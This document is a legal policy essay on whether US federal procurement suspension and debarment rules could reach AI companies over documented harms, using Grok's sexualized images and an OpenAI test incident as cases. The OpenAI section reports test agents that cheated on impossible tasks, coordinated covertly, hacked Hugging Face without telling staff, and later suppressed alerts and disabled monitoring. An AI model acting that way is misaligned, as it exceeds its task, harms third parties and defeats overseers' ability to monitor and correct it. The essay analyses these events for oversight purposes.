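# Should government procurement rules respond to documented harms from AI models?

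## How does the US government decide whether a company is fit to sell to it?

In the past few years, the US federal government has begun buying access to large AI models from private companies. The main rules for federal purchasing are in the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which binds executive agencies. Most of the FAR covers how to write, compete and manage contracts, but Part 9 sets out how officials judge whether a company is fit to hold a federal contract and how they can bar an unfit company from winning more.

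In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on the social network X. The posts were public and xAI apologized for them, but within about a week the Defense Department announced an award to the company worth up to $200 million. Under Part 9 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, two kinds of official can consider whether a company in that position is still fit to sell to the government. A contracting officer, who runs a single purchase, must do so before signing the contract. A suspending and debarring official can do so at any time, and can bar the company from new awards across the executive branch.

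### The check before each award

Before awarding a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the contracting officer must make a responsibility determination, a finding that the company is able and fit to perform that contract. If the available information does not clearly show this, the officer must find the company "nonresponsible". The criteria come from a statute, 41 U.S.C. 113. The company must have enough money, or a way of getting it, and be able to meet the delivery schedule alongside its other commitments. It needs the right organization, skills and equipment, and a satisfactory record of both performance and "integrity and business ethics". It must also be legally eligible for the award.

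Most of the criteria concern whether the company can deliver. The one that covers its conduct is "integrity and business ethics," a phrase that neither the statute nor the FAR defines. A contracting officer assessing a chatbot maker could count a public failure against its record, most easily if the company had concealed or lied about it. But the officer could equally treat bad output as a quality defect, which is weak evidence of dishonesty.

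Officers also work with limited information. Bidders sign a standard certification, FAR 52.209-5, which covers exclusions, recent convictions and fraud judgments, pending indictments, unpaid federal taxes and contracts terminated for default. It does not cover harm that a product has done to members of the public, so an officer who wants to weigh such harm has to find out about it some other way.

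A finding of nonresponsibility costs the company one contract. Another contracting officer can look at the same record a week later and sign. (Officers who keep turning a company away on the same ground, without any formal procedure, risk what lawyers call de facto debarment, which courts have restricted.)

### Suspension and debarment, step by step

Debarment bars a company from new federal awards for a fixed period, while suspension bars it temporarily during an investigation or legal proceeding. *Subpart 9.4* of the FAR sets the procedure for both and lists the permitted causes, from contract fraud to a catch-all for other serious matters.

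A case starts with a referral to an agency's suspending and debarring official. Every agency must have a procedure for reporting and investigating possible grounds for exclusion and for making these referrals. If several agencies have an interest in a case, as they well might if they license the same chatbot, the Interagency Suspension and Debarment Committee decides which agency will lead before any of them acts.

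The official may then send the company an informal "pre-notice letter", which does not exclude it from contracting. *Understanding Procurement-Based Suspension and Debarment in Federal Contracting* (McAdams, Elling and colleagues, 2026) describes the similar "show cause notice" as a chance for a company to address the agency's concerns while still eligible for contracts.

An official who decides to go further sends the company a formal notice of suspension or proposed debarment. The notice must name the cause and give reasons detailed enough for the company to know which conduct is at issue. Both suspension and proposed debarment take effect immediately. Agencies may not solicit offers from a company proposed for debarment or award it new contracts, even though the official has not yet decided whether to debar it.

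That early effect is contested. The Defense Department, the General Services Administration (GSA) and NASA, which issue the FAR jointly, revised the subpart in January 2025, and most of the five commenters on their draft asked them to drop the effect. These commenters argued that an official who needs to act immediately can already suspend a company, and that if the government would not choose to suspend, a proposal to debar should not exclude the company, especially before a hearing on disputed facts. Under the parallel rules for grants, a proposal alone does not exclude anyone. The three agencies defended this difference in their proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) as a way to protect taxpayers' money in procurement. They kept it in the final rule, the Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025), adding that they saw no overuse and that officials could send a pre-notice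 letter instead. Mondaq's *A Long Overdue Update Suspension and Debarment Under the FAR Today* describes the justification as debatable. The commenters are at least right about the sequence, since a company can lose new business for weeks or months before anyone has established the cause to the standard that debarment requires.

The company has 30 days to respond, in person, in writing or through a representative. To dispute the facts, it must identify specific facts that contradict the notice; a general denial is not enough. The response must also disclose the company's affiliates, any other exclusions, and any civil or criminal proceedings that arose from the same facts. An AI company facing several lawsuits over one incident would therefore have to disclose all of them to the official.

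Getting the government's evidence can be harder. A commenter on the 2025 rule asked that agencies be required to send the administrative record behind a notice, either with the notice or within five days of a request. The three agencies declined in the Federal Register and left the matter to each agency's discretion, although McAdams and colleagues write that agencies must provide the record.

The agency then holds a fact-finding hearing, but only if the company's response raises a genuine dispute over a material fact and the case does not already rest on a conviction or civil judgment (for debarment) or an indictment (for suspension). At the hearing, the company may appear with counsel, submit documents, call witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. In a case about a chatbot, the dispute might be over whether users had to trick the model into producing the harmful output, or whether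 engineers had switched off a safeguard. In suspension cases, the agency can refuse the hearing if prosecutors advise that it would prejudice a pending or planned legal case.

Then the official decides. In a debarment case without disputed facts, and with no suspension already running, the deadline is 45 days after the record closes, extendable for good cause. Proof of a cause does not settle the outcome. *Subpart 9.4* lists sixteen factors to consider, plus anything else relevant. Several of them would suit an inquiry into a model failure rather well:

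- whether the company had effective internal controls at the time
- whether it brought the problem to the government's attention promptly, investigated fully and shared the results
- whether its managers accept how serious the misconduct was and have acted to prevent a repeat
- whether it has a history of similar conduct, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted

Once a cause for debarment exists, the company must show that it is presently responsible and that debarment is unnecessary. An official deciding on a suspension must consider how serious the conduct was but may disregard the mitigating factors.

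In many cases the official can reach an administrative agreement with the company instead of excluding or clearing it. The company stays eligible in return for reforms, reporting and often outside monitoring. The official must post the agreement in a federal database on contractor integrity, and the 2025 rule makes no exception for companies that approached the government on their own initiative. A company can also agree to a voluntary exclusion for a set period.

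If the official excludes the company, the agency has three working days to enter it in the System for Award Management (SAM), the government's online database of exclusions. A company is excluded as soon as its debarment is proposed, so it can be listed before the final decision. Contracting officers must check SAM after receiving offers and again immediately before awarding a contract.

Debarment should last as long as the seriousness of the cause warrants, generally no more than three years. The official considers any time already spent under suspension when setting the period. The official can later extend the debarment, but not solely because of the original facts, and can shorten it for reasons such as new evidence or a genuine change of owners or managers. A suspension must end after 12 months if no legal proceedings have begun, though federal prosecutors can ask to extend that limit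 to 18 months.

An exclusion applies throughout the executive branch, unless the head of an agency or a designee states in writing compelling reasons for that agency to keep dealing with the company. It also extends to grants, loans and other federal assistance. By default it covers every division of the company, but the official who imposes it can limit it to particular divisions or commodities, so an exclusion could conceivably cover only one line of AI products. In reply to a commenter, the three agencies said that the FAR does not cover "other transaction" agreements, a more flexible kind of deal common in defense prototyping.

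### How much proof each one takes

Suspension requires "adequate evidence", which the FAR defines as information sufficient to support a reasonable belief that a particular act or omission occurred. Officials are supposed to consider how much information they have, how credible it is, whether anything corroborates the important allegations, and what they can reasonably infer. An indictment meets the standard automatically, as does an official finding of fact or law by a federal, state or local body. A state regulator's ruling that a chatbot maker had broken the law would therefore be adequate evidence of what it found. A complaint filed by a state attorney general would not qualify automatically. Neither would a foreign regulator's findings, although an official could still weigh them.

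To suspend a company, the official must have evidence and must also conclude that the government needs protection immediately, before the investigation or court case has finished. The official has wide discretion in judging this need and may infer it from the nature of the conduct or from the company's existing or potential business with the government.

To debar a company, an official needs a "preponderance of the evidence", the usual standard in civil lawsuits. This means that, after comparing the information on both sides, the official finds the fact at issue more likely true than not. If a court has already convicted the company or entered a civil judgment against it, the official can rely on that result.

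Harmful outputs from AI models often leave screenshots and logs, and companies sometimes publish their own accounts of what went wrong, so it may be relatively easy to prove that an incident happened. The public record is less likely to include what the company knew beforehand and what it chose to do about it, which bear on whether anyone should trust the company now.

### What the official is judging

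Both measures are discretionary, so an official does not have to exclude anyone even when a cause is proven. *Subpart 9.4* allows exclusion only to protect the government, not to punish. In line with this policy, the 2025 rule replaced "sanctions" with "remedies" in the passage that states it.

A company is fit to sell to the government if it is presently responsible, meaning that the government can trust it now to deal honestly and competently. Past conduct matters as evidence of whether that trust is warranted. Suppose a company's image generator produced thousands of sexualized pictures of real people, and the company then withdrew the feature, replaced the managers who had ignored warnings and gave investigators its records. An official could reasonably find it presently responsible despite the grave harm. A company that had caused less damage but denied the problem and left the feature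 running might fare worse. Some people want exclusion to express public condemnation or compensate victims, but this procedure does neither.

Neither the FAR nor the parallel rules for grants define "present responsibility". When a commenter on the 2025 rule asked for a definition, the three agencies answered that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) had concluded in 1987, when it wrote guidelines for grants, that a definition was unnecessary. They referred the suggestion to the interagency committee for further consideration and left the text unchanged.

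A fixed definition could miss new kinds of misconduct, and companies can already learn a good deal from the listed factors about what officials will look at. But the factors apply once someone has identified wrongdoing, and they help less in deciding which conduct makes a supplier untrustworthy. If a company performed every federal contract properly but its model harmed members of the public, neither the company nor the official can tell from the text whether that harm makes the company untrustworthy.

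### Measures that resemble exclusion

Debarment is easy to confuse with the other tools an agency can use to get rid of a chatbot. Termination ends one contract, either because the company defaulted or because the agency no longer wants the work, but does not by itself stop the company from competing for others. In a suspension of use, an agency stops using one model under a contract, but the company remains eligible for other awards. Statutory ineligibility arises under a separate law or regulation, which sets its conditions and duration. Supply chain risk exclusion is a national security power to bar a technology supplier under 10 U.S.C. 3252 or 41 U.S.C. 4713. The Department of War (the Defense Department's name for itself since September 2025) used this kind of power against the AI company Anthropic in 2026.

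### Which text is in force

Two versions of Part 9 are in use. In April 2025, an executive order on "common sense" in procurement set off a rewrite of the whole FAR, called the Revolutionary FAR Overhaul. The Federal Acquisition Regulatory Council, which oversees the rulebook, posted its new Part 9 that August and announced it in *FAR Overhaul New Model Deviation Text* (2025). Agencies can adopt a "model deviation" in place of the codified text before formal rulemaking is complete. In *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 9*, Koses (2025) instructed GSA's buyers to follow the new version from November 3, 2025. The defense department issued its own deviation, *DoD RFO Deviation Part 09*, signed by Tenaglia.

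The rewrite changed little about suspension and debarment. Schwabe's *Updates to FAR Contractor Qualifications, Protests, Quality Assurance, and Terminations* says the council concentrated on shortening Part 9 and using plainer language because statutes dictate much of it. Koses lists subpart 9.4 as retained with plain-language edits, and includes 41 U.S.C. 113, the source of the integrity criterion, among the surviving statutory requirements.

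The rules on responsibility determinations lost more, including the section on "special standards", which had told contracting officers to develop extra criteria, with specialists' help, when a particular purchase called for them. A contracting officer buying AI systems might have used that section to require, for example, a record of competent incident response. Koses notes that the material may move to non-regulatory guidance. The deletion removes an explicit instruction but does not obviously forbid an agency from writing such a requirement into a solicitation.

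Formal rulemaking began in June 2026, when OMB (2026) announced the first of three batches of proposed rules. The proposed rule for Part 9 came in the second batch, on September 18, and the comment period closed on October 19, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026). The law firm Wiley lists no final rule in its tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking* (2026), and warns that the proposals as a group go further than the deviation text.

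For now, the codified Part 9 has not been replaced, but agencies that have adopted deviations, including GSA and the defense department, apply the overhaul text. A given contract may fall under either version, or eventually under the final rule, as Wiley explains in *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. Which version applies makes little difference to the procedure for excluding a company, because the overhaul kept subpart 9.4.

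On March 26, 2026, the president signed an executive order against what it called racially discriminatory diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) activities by contractors. By April 20, *Supplement to the FAR Class Deviations* (Koses, 2026) had put into effect at GSA a new contract clause on the subject and an amendment that made breach of the clause a ground for both suspension and debarment. The executive branch thus added a new cause for exclusion less than four weeks after the order, without waiting for public comment. It could presumably do the same for harm caused by AI models. Neither the codified list of causes nor the April amendment mentions AI, so an official who wanted to act on such harm would have to use a cause written for something else.

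## Would documented AI harms count as grounds for suspension or debarment?

Documented AI harms would probably count, but only under a catch-all clause that leaves most of the decision to the official's judgment. The FAR lists the causes for debarment in section 9.406-2 and the causes for suspension in 9.407-2. Both lists deal mainly with fraud, theft, unpaid taxes and broken contracts, and harm to the public from an AI model fits almost none of the specific entries. The catch-all at the end of each list covers "any other cause" serious enough to affect a company's present responsibility.

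### The causes and the mitigating factors

The first grounds for debarment in *Subpart 9.4* are convictions and civil judgments for offenses including fraud in winning or performing a public contract, antitrust violations in bidding, theft, bribery, destroying records and making false statements. They also cover any other offense that indicates "a lack of business integrity or business honesty" and seriously and directly affects a company's present responsibility.

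For other causes, the official needs only a preponderance of the evidence, not a court ruling. A company can lose eligibility for seriously violating a government contract, such as by willfully failing to perform it or by performing badly on a series of contracts. It can also lose eligibility if its principals (owners, directors and senior managers) knowingly failed to tell the government about certain crimes connected with a federal contract.

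The catch-all ground does not require a conviction, contract or crime, but the official must still prove the facts and show that they bear on whether the government can trust the company now.

The suspension list covers nearly the same conduct, but the official can act before a conviction or judgment if there is adequate evidence that a company committed a listed offense, such as making false statements. This could matter for AI companies because several accusations against them concern what they told the public about safety.

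An "unfair trade practice" is a cause for both suspension and debarment, but the FAR defines the phrase narrowly. It covers certain import violations under the Tariff Act, certain export control violations, and knowingly false statements about the foreign content of goods. A consumer protection judgment against a chatbot maker would not qualify under this cause, even if it came under the laws against unfair business practices that California and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce.

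Once a cause exists, the official weighs it against the factors in 9.406-1. Besides internal controls, prompt reporting and any history of similar conduct, these include:

- whether the company cooperated fully with investigators
- whether it has paid, or agreed to pay, its penalties and made restitution
- whether it disciplined the people responsible and introduced new controls or training
- whether it has had enough time to remove the circumstances that led to the problem
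- whether its principals tolerated the wrongdoing, how senior the people involved were, and how far the wrongdoing spread

Similar exclusions or settlements at state and local level count too. No factor decides the matter alone.

Nearly all of the grounds for suspension or debarment depend on a person having done something wrong. So does the FAR's rule on imputation, which lets an official treat the misconduct of an officer, employee or "other individual associated with a contractor" as the company's own. An AI model is not an individual, so an official would have to base the case on what people at the company decided to release, what they tested, which warnings they ignored and what they told others.

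### Grok's sexualized images

In December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to "undress" women and children in photographs. Grok often complied, and the results spread on X. Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), a letter from the advocacy group and its allies, gives a rate of about one nonconsensual sexual image per minute for December 28, which would be about 1,440 images over a full day. The estimate came from Copyleaks, a deepfake-detection company, and the Washington Post article the letter cites applied it only to "one point last week".

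Early in 2026, 35 attorneys general from states, territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI, which owns both X and Grok. They said users had posted tens of thousands of such images. That would take two weeks or more at the Copyleaks rate, so the two rough figures are compatible. The D.C. Attorney General's *Attorney General Schwalb Demands That X Stop Flood* summarizes the letter. The coalition wrote that Grok had altered pictures of children to show them in minimal clothing and sexual situations, and that the outputs might violate state and federal civil and criminal laws. It asked xAI how it would end Grok's ability to make such images, remove existing ones, act against users who had made illegal content, and let people on X control whether Grok could edit their posts.

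State investigations ran alongside the letter. Branch, in *The Case for Suspending Grok's Federal Deployment*, reports that California's attorney general opened one and sent xAI a cease-and-desist demand, and that Arizona's announced another. In Texas, state representatives wrote to their attorney general about a new law against using AI to create child pornography. (Branch works for Public Citizen and was arguing that agencies should stop using Grok pending a review, which is a milder step than excluding xAI.)

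Musk replied that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". He said that Grok made images only when users asked, and that the company immediately fixed bugs when "adversarial hacking" of prompts produced something unexpected. His first claim does not contradict the attorneys general, who had described minimal clothing rather than nudity. xAI also met some of the attorneys general and introduced restrictions, which they called limited but which appeared to have reduced the volume of such images. Branch cites independent tests in which Grok's separate website and app still produced sexualized pictures after the changes.

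At that stage an official would have had to rely mainly on the catch-all. xAI faced investigations and demands but no judgment, and the images appeared on a consumer platform, outside any federal contract. Another possible ground for suspension was an offense showing a lack of business integrity, since California's demand treated the creation of child sexual abuse material as a crime. But the attorneys general had written only that Grok's outputs "may violate" the law. The official would also have needed adequate evidence that the company itself, and not just its users, had committed an offense.

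Proving that Grok made the images would be easy, since so many of them were public. The evidence of what xAI knew is also fairly good. In February 2025, Musk invited users to post their "best unhinged NSFW Grok post", and advocacy groups warned the White House about the model's safeguards months before the images appeared. According to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Co-Leads Letter to xAI*, the coalition noted that xAI had used Grok's permissiveness as a selling point and concluded that the ability to make these images "appears to be a feature, not a bug". If that is right, the harm resulted from a product decision for which people at the company are answerable.

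The case is weaker on present responsibility. The restrictions were partial, so the fault arguably remained in January. But an official acting in December 2026 would need to test Grok again, because evidence from last winter cannot establish how it behaves now. To suspend xAI, the official would also need to explain why the government, rather than people on X, needed immediate protection. Agencies that use a chatbot to draft documents do not face the same risk as the women in those photographs, though they do face a reputational risk.

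### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them as agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks with little supervision. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into a vulnerable program and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to isolate them from one another and from the internet.

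Some of the agents' tasks were accidentally impossible. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and that agents could exchange messages through a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents exchanged messages this way, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that hacking a real company was outside the assignment, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), but none of them alerted OpenAI's staff.

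The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced it on July 21 and attributed it to stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability. Hugging Face found that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, data or applications. In a report on August 26, OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research infrastructure. The company described its repairs as more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and additional monitoring, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

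OpenAI also let three outside researchers spend six days at the company and read unredacted transcripts. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report is good evidence of what the agents did but much less useful for judging the company's conduct, because OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs were outside the researchers' scope. OpenAI could also redact non-public information from the published version, although the researchers wrote that, except where noted, the company had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

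On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also describes unauthorized access to code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. In one known case of the last kind, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

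Here too, the catch-all is the natural ground for suspension or debarment. Hacking is a federal crime, but the main statute requires a person to act knowingly or intentionally, and nothing public suggests that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack Hugging Face. Still, an official could easily prove that the attack happened, because OpenAI admitted it, Hugging Face confirmed it and outside researchers reconstructed it.

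What OpenAI knew beforehand is in dispute. California alleges that the company tested models it knew to be dangerous, deliberately without the safeguards it puts on public releases, and that in the preceding weeks it "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped. An official would have to determine which it did, because missing the signs suggests poor monitoring, while ignoring them would be much stronger evidence that the company's managers don't deserve trust. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, which supports the explanation that it missed the signs but also suggests that its monitoring was poor.

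The repairs may not settle the question of present responsibility either. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and that researchers do not expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has called for investigations into root causes, including whether a developer's planned fixes would reliably address them. Then in October, as Boone notes, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. On this evidence, the fault seems at least partly ongoing.

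The most damaging allegation against OpenAI concerns its candor. California says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents, and that it answered subpoenas mainly with public material and redacted messages. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as a broader definition of an incident or cases that staff were still reviewing. But if OpenAI withheld serious incidents while assuring the public that its testing was secure, officials would have the kind of evidence usually used to justify suspension or debarment. OpenAI's spokesperson told Boone that the company had been transparent and engaged constructively with the attorney general, and that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified.

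Based on the public record, I expect a careful official would send either company a letter asking it to show why exclusion was unnecessary, but would not propose debarment.

The case against xAI is stronger than the case against OpenAI on what the company chose to do, but weaker on whether the danger continues.

### Which lawsuits and investigations could supply a listed cause?

A court judgment against an AI company could let an official suspend or debar it without relying on the catch-all ground. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026). Those cases are pending, as are more than a dozen private suits. The states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged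 delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states.

In November, California sued under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and also claimed that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance. The state seeks court orders, restitution, the surrender of profits, and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants.

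The FTC is at an earlier stage. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

How much any of these cases helps an official depends on how it ends. *Subpart 9.4* defines a civil judgment broadly enough to include some settlements, but the judgment must still be for a kind of wrongdoing that the subpart lists.

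| Outcome | Listed cause for debarment? | Other use to an official |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction or guilty plea for fraud, false statements or a similar offense | Yes | Supports suspension as well |
| Deferred prosecution agreement for such an offense | Yes if a court takes part; otherwise only if the company admits guilt | Its terms may show repair |
| Civil judgment that the company deceived the public | Probably, as false statements or an offense showing dishonesty | Strong evidence on present responsibility |
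| Civil judgment for nuisance, negligence or a defective product | Probably not | Its findings can support the catch-all |
| Settlement or agreed court order | Only if it creates civil liability for the alleged acts, and those acts are of a listed kind | Reforms and payments count in mitigation |
| FTC administrative order | No, because no court has ruled | Any findings are adequate evidence for suspension |
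| Complaint, subpoena or open investigation | No | A reason to ask the company questions |

The legal theory therefore matters as much as who wins. If a California court found that OpenAI had lied about its safeguards, the judgment would come close to matching the "false statements" entry. If it found only that the testing endangered the public, an official would again have to rely on the catch-all, though with far better evidence. Settlements are harder to classify because companies commonly settle without admitting anything, and their lawyers would argue that such a deal creates a duty to pay but no liability "for the complained of wrongful acts".

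A suspension could also expire before the states' cases finish. Legal proceedings can extend it past the usual time limit, but under the FAR only criminal cases and civil cases to which "the Government" is a party qualify. "The Government" most naturally means the federal government, so California's suit would not extend a suspension.

### Public harm, model error and misuse

Harm to the public is not a breach of a federal contract, and an official who relies on it must explain why it matters to the government as a buyer. The closest studied parallel is labor law. *Assessing Contractor Labor Law Violations Responsibility and Debarment* (Yukins and Drabkin, 2024), a summary of work for the Defense Department, treats a violation as something that should start an inquiry but should not normally lead to exclusion by itself. Under this approach, whether the violation occurred on federal work is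 relevant but not decisive. The company's response matters most, and debarment should follow if it took no steps to fix the problem.

They also separate the risk that a supplier will perform badly from the risk that dealing with it will damage the government's reputation. An AI incident may involve both risks if an agency uses the model that failed. OpenAI could fairly answer that agencies buy its released products, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on experimental models with safeguards removed. California would presumably reply that anyone with a computer on the internet is exposed to the next escape. That includes federal agencies, but refusing to buy from OpenAI would not stop the company from running tests.

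In practice, the government tolerates a good deal of lawbreaking by contractors outside their government contracts. Yukins and Drabkin report that four of the ten largest defense contractors had repeat or willful violations of federal wage law on record. Such violators received a quarter of the money going to the top 100 contractors. Disasters can be an exception. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended BP in 2012 after the company agreed to plead guilty over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but none of the AI cases has yet produced a guilty plea.

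The executive branch could narrow the gap with an AI safety clause modeled on the contract clause it issued on diversity programs in April 2026. Breaching that clause is a ground for exclusion. According to Sheppard Mullin's *FAR Overhaul Continues* (2026), it covers commercial products and services and requires contractors to report violations by their subcontractors. An AI safety version would let an official cite a breach of contract instead of arguing from harm to third parties.

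Developers cannot fully predict what a model will do, so a bad output may reveal little about the company's integrity. It does bear on integrity when people at the company knew of the defect and released the model anyway, hid the defect, or lied about it. The causes for suspension and debarment were written with that kind of conduct in mind, so internal emails and test results from before an incident would usually be more useful to an official than more screenshots of bad outputs.

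Blame is also harder to assign when customers misuse a model. Some of the Grok images of children violated the service's terms, and the people who requested them bear responsibility. But a company has a weak case for blaming only its users if it could foresee the misuse and marketed the permissiveness that allowed it. Pennsylvania's attorney general called the users' behavior "all too predictable". OpenAI cannot blame customers for the Hugging Face incident, because no customer was involved and the agents were running in its own tests.

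Treating every disclosed incident as a possible ground for exclusion may also discourage companies from being open. Yukins and Drabkin warn that companies may resist settling labor cases if settlements count against them later. Wijk and colleagues had a similar worry that their own report might discourage AI developers from inviting outside investigators. They acknowledge that this influenced some editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. An official can reduce the problem by giving real credit for prompt and full disclosure, as the mitigating factors allow.

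### How would the deciding official find out?

Most of this would not reach contracting officers through formal channels. Before awarding a contract above a set value, a contracting officer must check the Federal Awardee Performance and Integrity Information System (FAPIIS), the government's database on contractor integrity. According to the overhauled text of Part 9, *FAR Overhaul*, the database covers criminal, civil and administrative proceedings connected with a government contract, along with terminations for default, earlier findings of nonresponsibility, exclusions and administrative agreements. It includes state administrative proceedings only if they concern performance of a federal contract or grant. The Grok images, the Hugging Face attack and California's suit would not in themselves be recorded there.

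Bidders sign a certification that asks about certain indictments, convictions and civil judgments. If a company reports one, the contracting officer must notify the agency's suspension and debarment staff before making the award. A fraud judgment in one of the state cases could therefore trigger a referral. Mondaq quotes a recurring appropriations provision that blocks contracts with a corporation convicted of a federal felony in the past 24 months, unless an agency has considered suspension or debarment and decided that it is unnecessary.

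The mandatory disclosure rule covers only matters connected with the award, performance or closeout of a federal contract. Within that limit, a company's principals must tell the government in good time when they have credible evidence of a False Claims Act violation, a significant overpayment, or a federal crime involving fraud, conflict of interest, bribery or gratuities. Knowingly failing to do so is a cause for exclusion until three years after final payment on the contract. A lawyer might argue that hacking qualifies as fraud, since the main federal computer crime statute has that word in its title, but the attack on Hugging Face would still lack the link to a contract. A company that lied to an agency about a model's safety to win a sale would be in a much worse position, because the lie would be connected with the award.

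A suspending and debarring official would probably learn of an AI harm informally. Contracting officers may consult publications, customers, other agencies and trade associations when they judge a company's responsibility, and can refer what they find to that official. But Part 9 doesn't require anyone to collect AI incident reports, and Yukins and Drabkin found that officials often lack the information they need even on labor violations, which the Labor Department publishes in a database. Public Citizen and its allies addressed their letter on Grok to the White House budget office, which writes AI policy for agencies, rather than to a debarring official.

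A company may have its own reasons to disclose a problem. Under *Subpart 9.4*, a contractor that has reason to know of a cause for suspension bears the burden of promptly presenting evidence of its corrective measures. It is hard to say when an AI incident triggers this burden, because none of the listed causes mentions such incidents. A clearer duty to disclose would have to come from the contract, and the General Services Administration has drafted notice requirements for AI suppliers.

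## What would suspending an AI vendor stop agencies from buying?

A suspension would stop most new purchases from the company itself. But agencies could keep using the models they had already paid for, and they could still get the same models through other companies' products. Debarment and proposed debarment have the same effects.

### New awards, orders and existing contracts

Section 9.405 of *Subpart 9.4* bars agencies from awarding new contracts to an excluded company and from consenting to its work as a subcontractor. Contracting officers must reject its sealed bids and may not evaluate its proposals. The company also may not deal with the government as another contractor's agent or representative, so its sales staff could not negotiate on behalf of a reseller.

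Existing contracts normally continue unless the agency head directs otherwise. Contracting staff, technical staff and lawyers should review any termination first. The agency cannot exercise an option to extend the contract, add new work, or place orders under the Federal Supply Schedules, a set of pre-negotiated contracts that any agency can use. Under an indefinite-quantity contract, it can order only up to the minimum the government guaranteed.

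For a chatbot subscription, the renewal date can matter more than the date of the suspension. An agency that bought a one-year subscription the week before a 12-month suspension began could use the model for nearly all of the suspension. But adding 5,000 users halfway through would probably count as new work.

The Congressional Research Service's 2015 legal overview, *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors*, says an agency head can waive these limits for a compelling reason, which only some agencies' regulations define. It also says agencies do not regularly tell one another about their waivers. Courts do not review the finding of a compelling reason itself, but a competitor can protest the resulting award.

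An agency that uses a chatbot to draft documents would have a weak case for a waiver, because it could buy a rival model. GSA described Grok as the final frontier model to join its range when it announced its OneGov agreement for Grok, a government-wide price deal with xAI. The case would be stronger for a model built into a classified system, where a replacement might take months to install and approve.

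### Buying through a reseller

Agencies often buy software from a reseller, which holds the government contract and gets the product from its maker. Suspending the maker does not exclude the reseller, but the reseller may not enter into a subcontract worth more than $45,000 with the suspended maker unless there is a compelling reason.

The rewritten Part 44 of the rulebook, *FAR Overhaul*, defines subcontractors to include any supplier, distributor or vendor, and it counts purchase orders as subcontracts. If the same definitions govern the $45,000 limit, the limit could still apply when a reseller with a long-standing supply agreement places its next large order.

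The limit depends on price, regardless of how many people will use the product, and AI companies have sold access to agencies for almost nothing. GSA's agreement with xAI priced Grok at 42 cents per organization. An agency could not place a new order directly with a suspended company even at that price, but a reseller's purchase of the model for a similar sum would be far below the limit.

A reseller that believes it has a compelling reason to sign a subcontract above $45,000 with an excluded company must first notify the contracting officer in writing. Under the standard contract clause, *Protecting the Government's Interest When Subcontracting With Contractors Debarred* (2025), the notice must name the company, give the reseller's reasons for using it, state what the reseller knows about the exclusion, and explain how the reseller will protect the government's interests.

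The clause requires the reseller to give notice but not to get approval. Contracting officers can refuse consent to some subcontracts, but under Part 44 the consent rules do not apply to prime contracts for commercial products or services, which would include most chatbot subscriptions. The reseller, which has a sale at stake, is therefore the first to judge whether its reason is compelling. A contracting officer who disagreed could still decline to order.

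### Is a chatbot an off-the-shelf item?

The limit on subcontracts does not apply to commercially available off-the-shelf items. The clause defines such an item as an "item of supply" that is a commercial product, sells in substantial quantities on the open market and reaches the government without modification.

Software that an agency installs on its own computers could fit this definition. Most chatbots run on the maker's or a cloud provider's computers, so they look more like a service. The clause mentions commercial services elsewhere but leaves them out of this definition. A reseller could reasonably argue that it is selling a software license, which is a product however the customer accesses the software. But the wording better supports the narrower reading, which excludes chatbots hosted this way.

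The exception would not cover versions made only for government customers, such as Anthropic's "Claude Gov" models, because the public cannot buy them. It therefore favors a company's ordinary commercial model over one altered for government use, even if the alterations made it safer. This would be perverse in xAI's case, because the sexualized images came from the version of Grok that it offered to the public.

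### Models inside other companies' products

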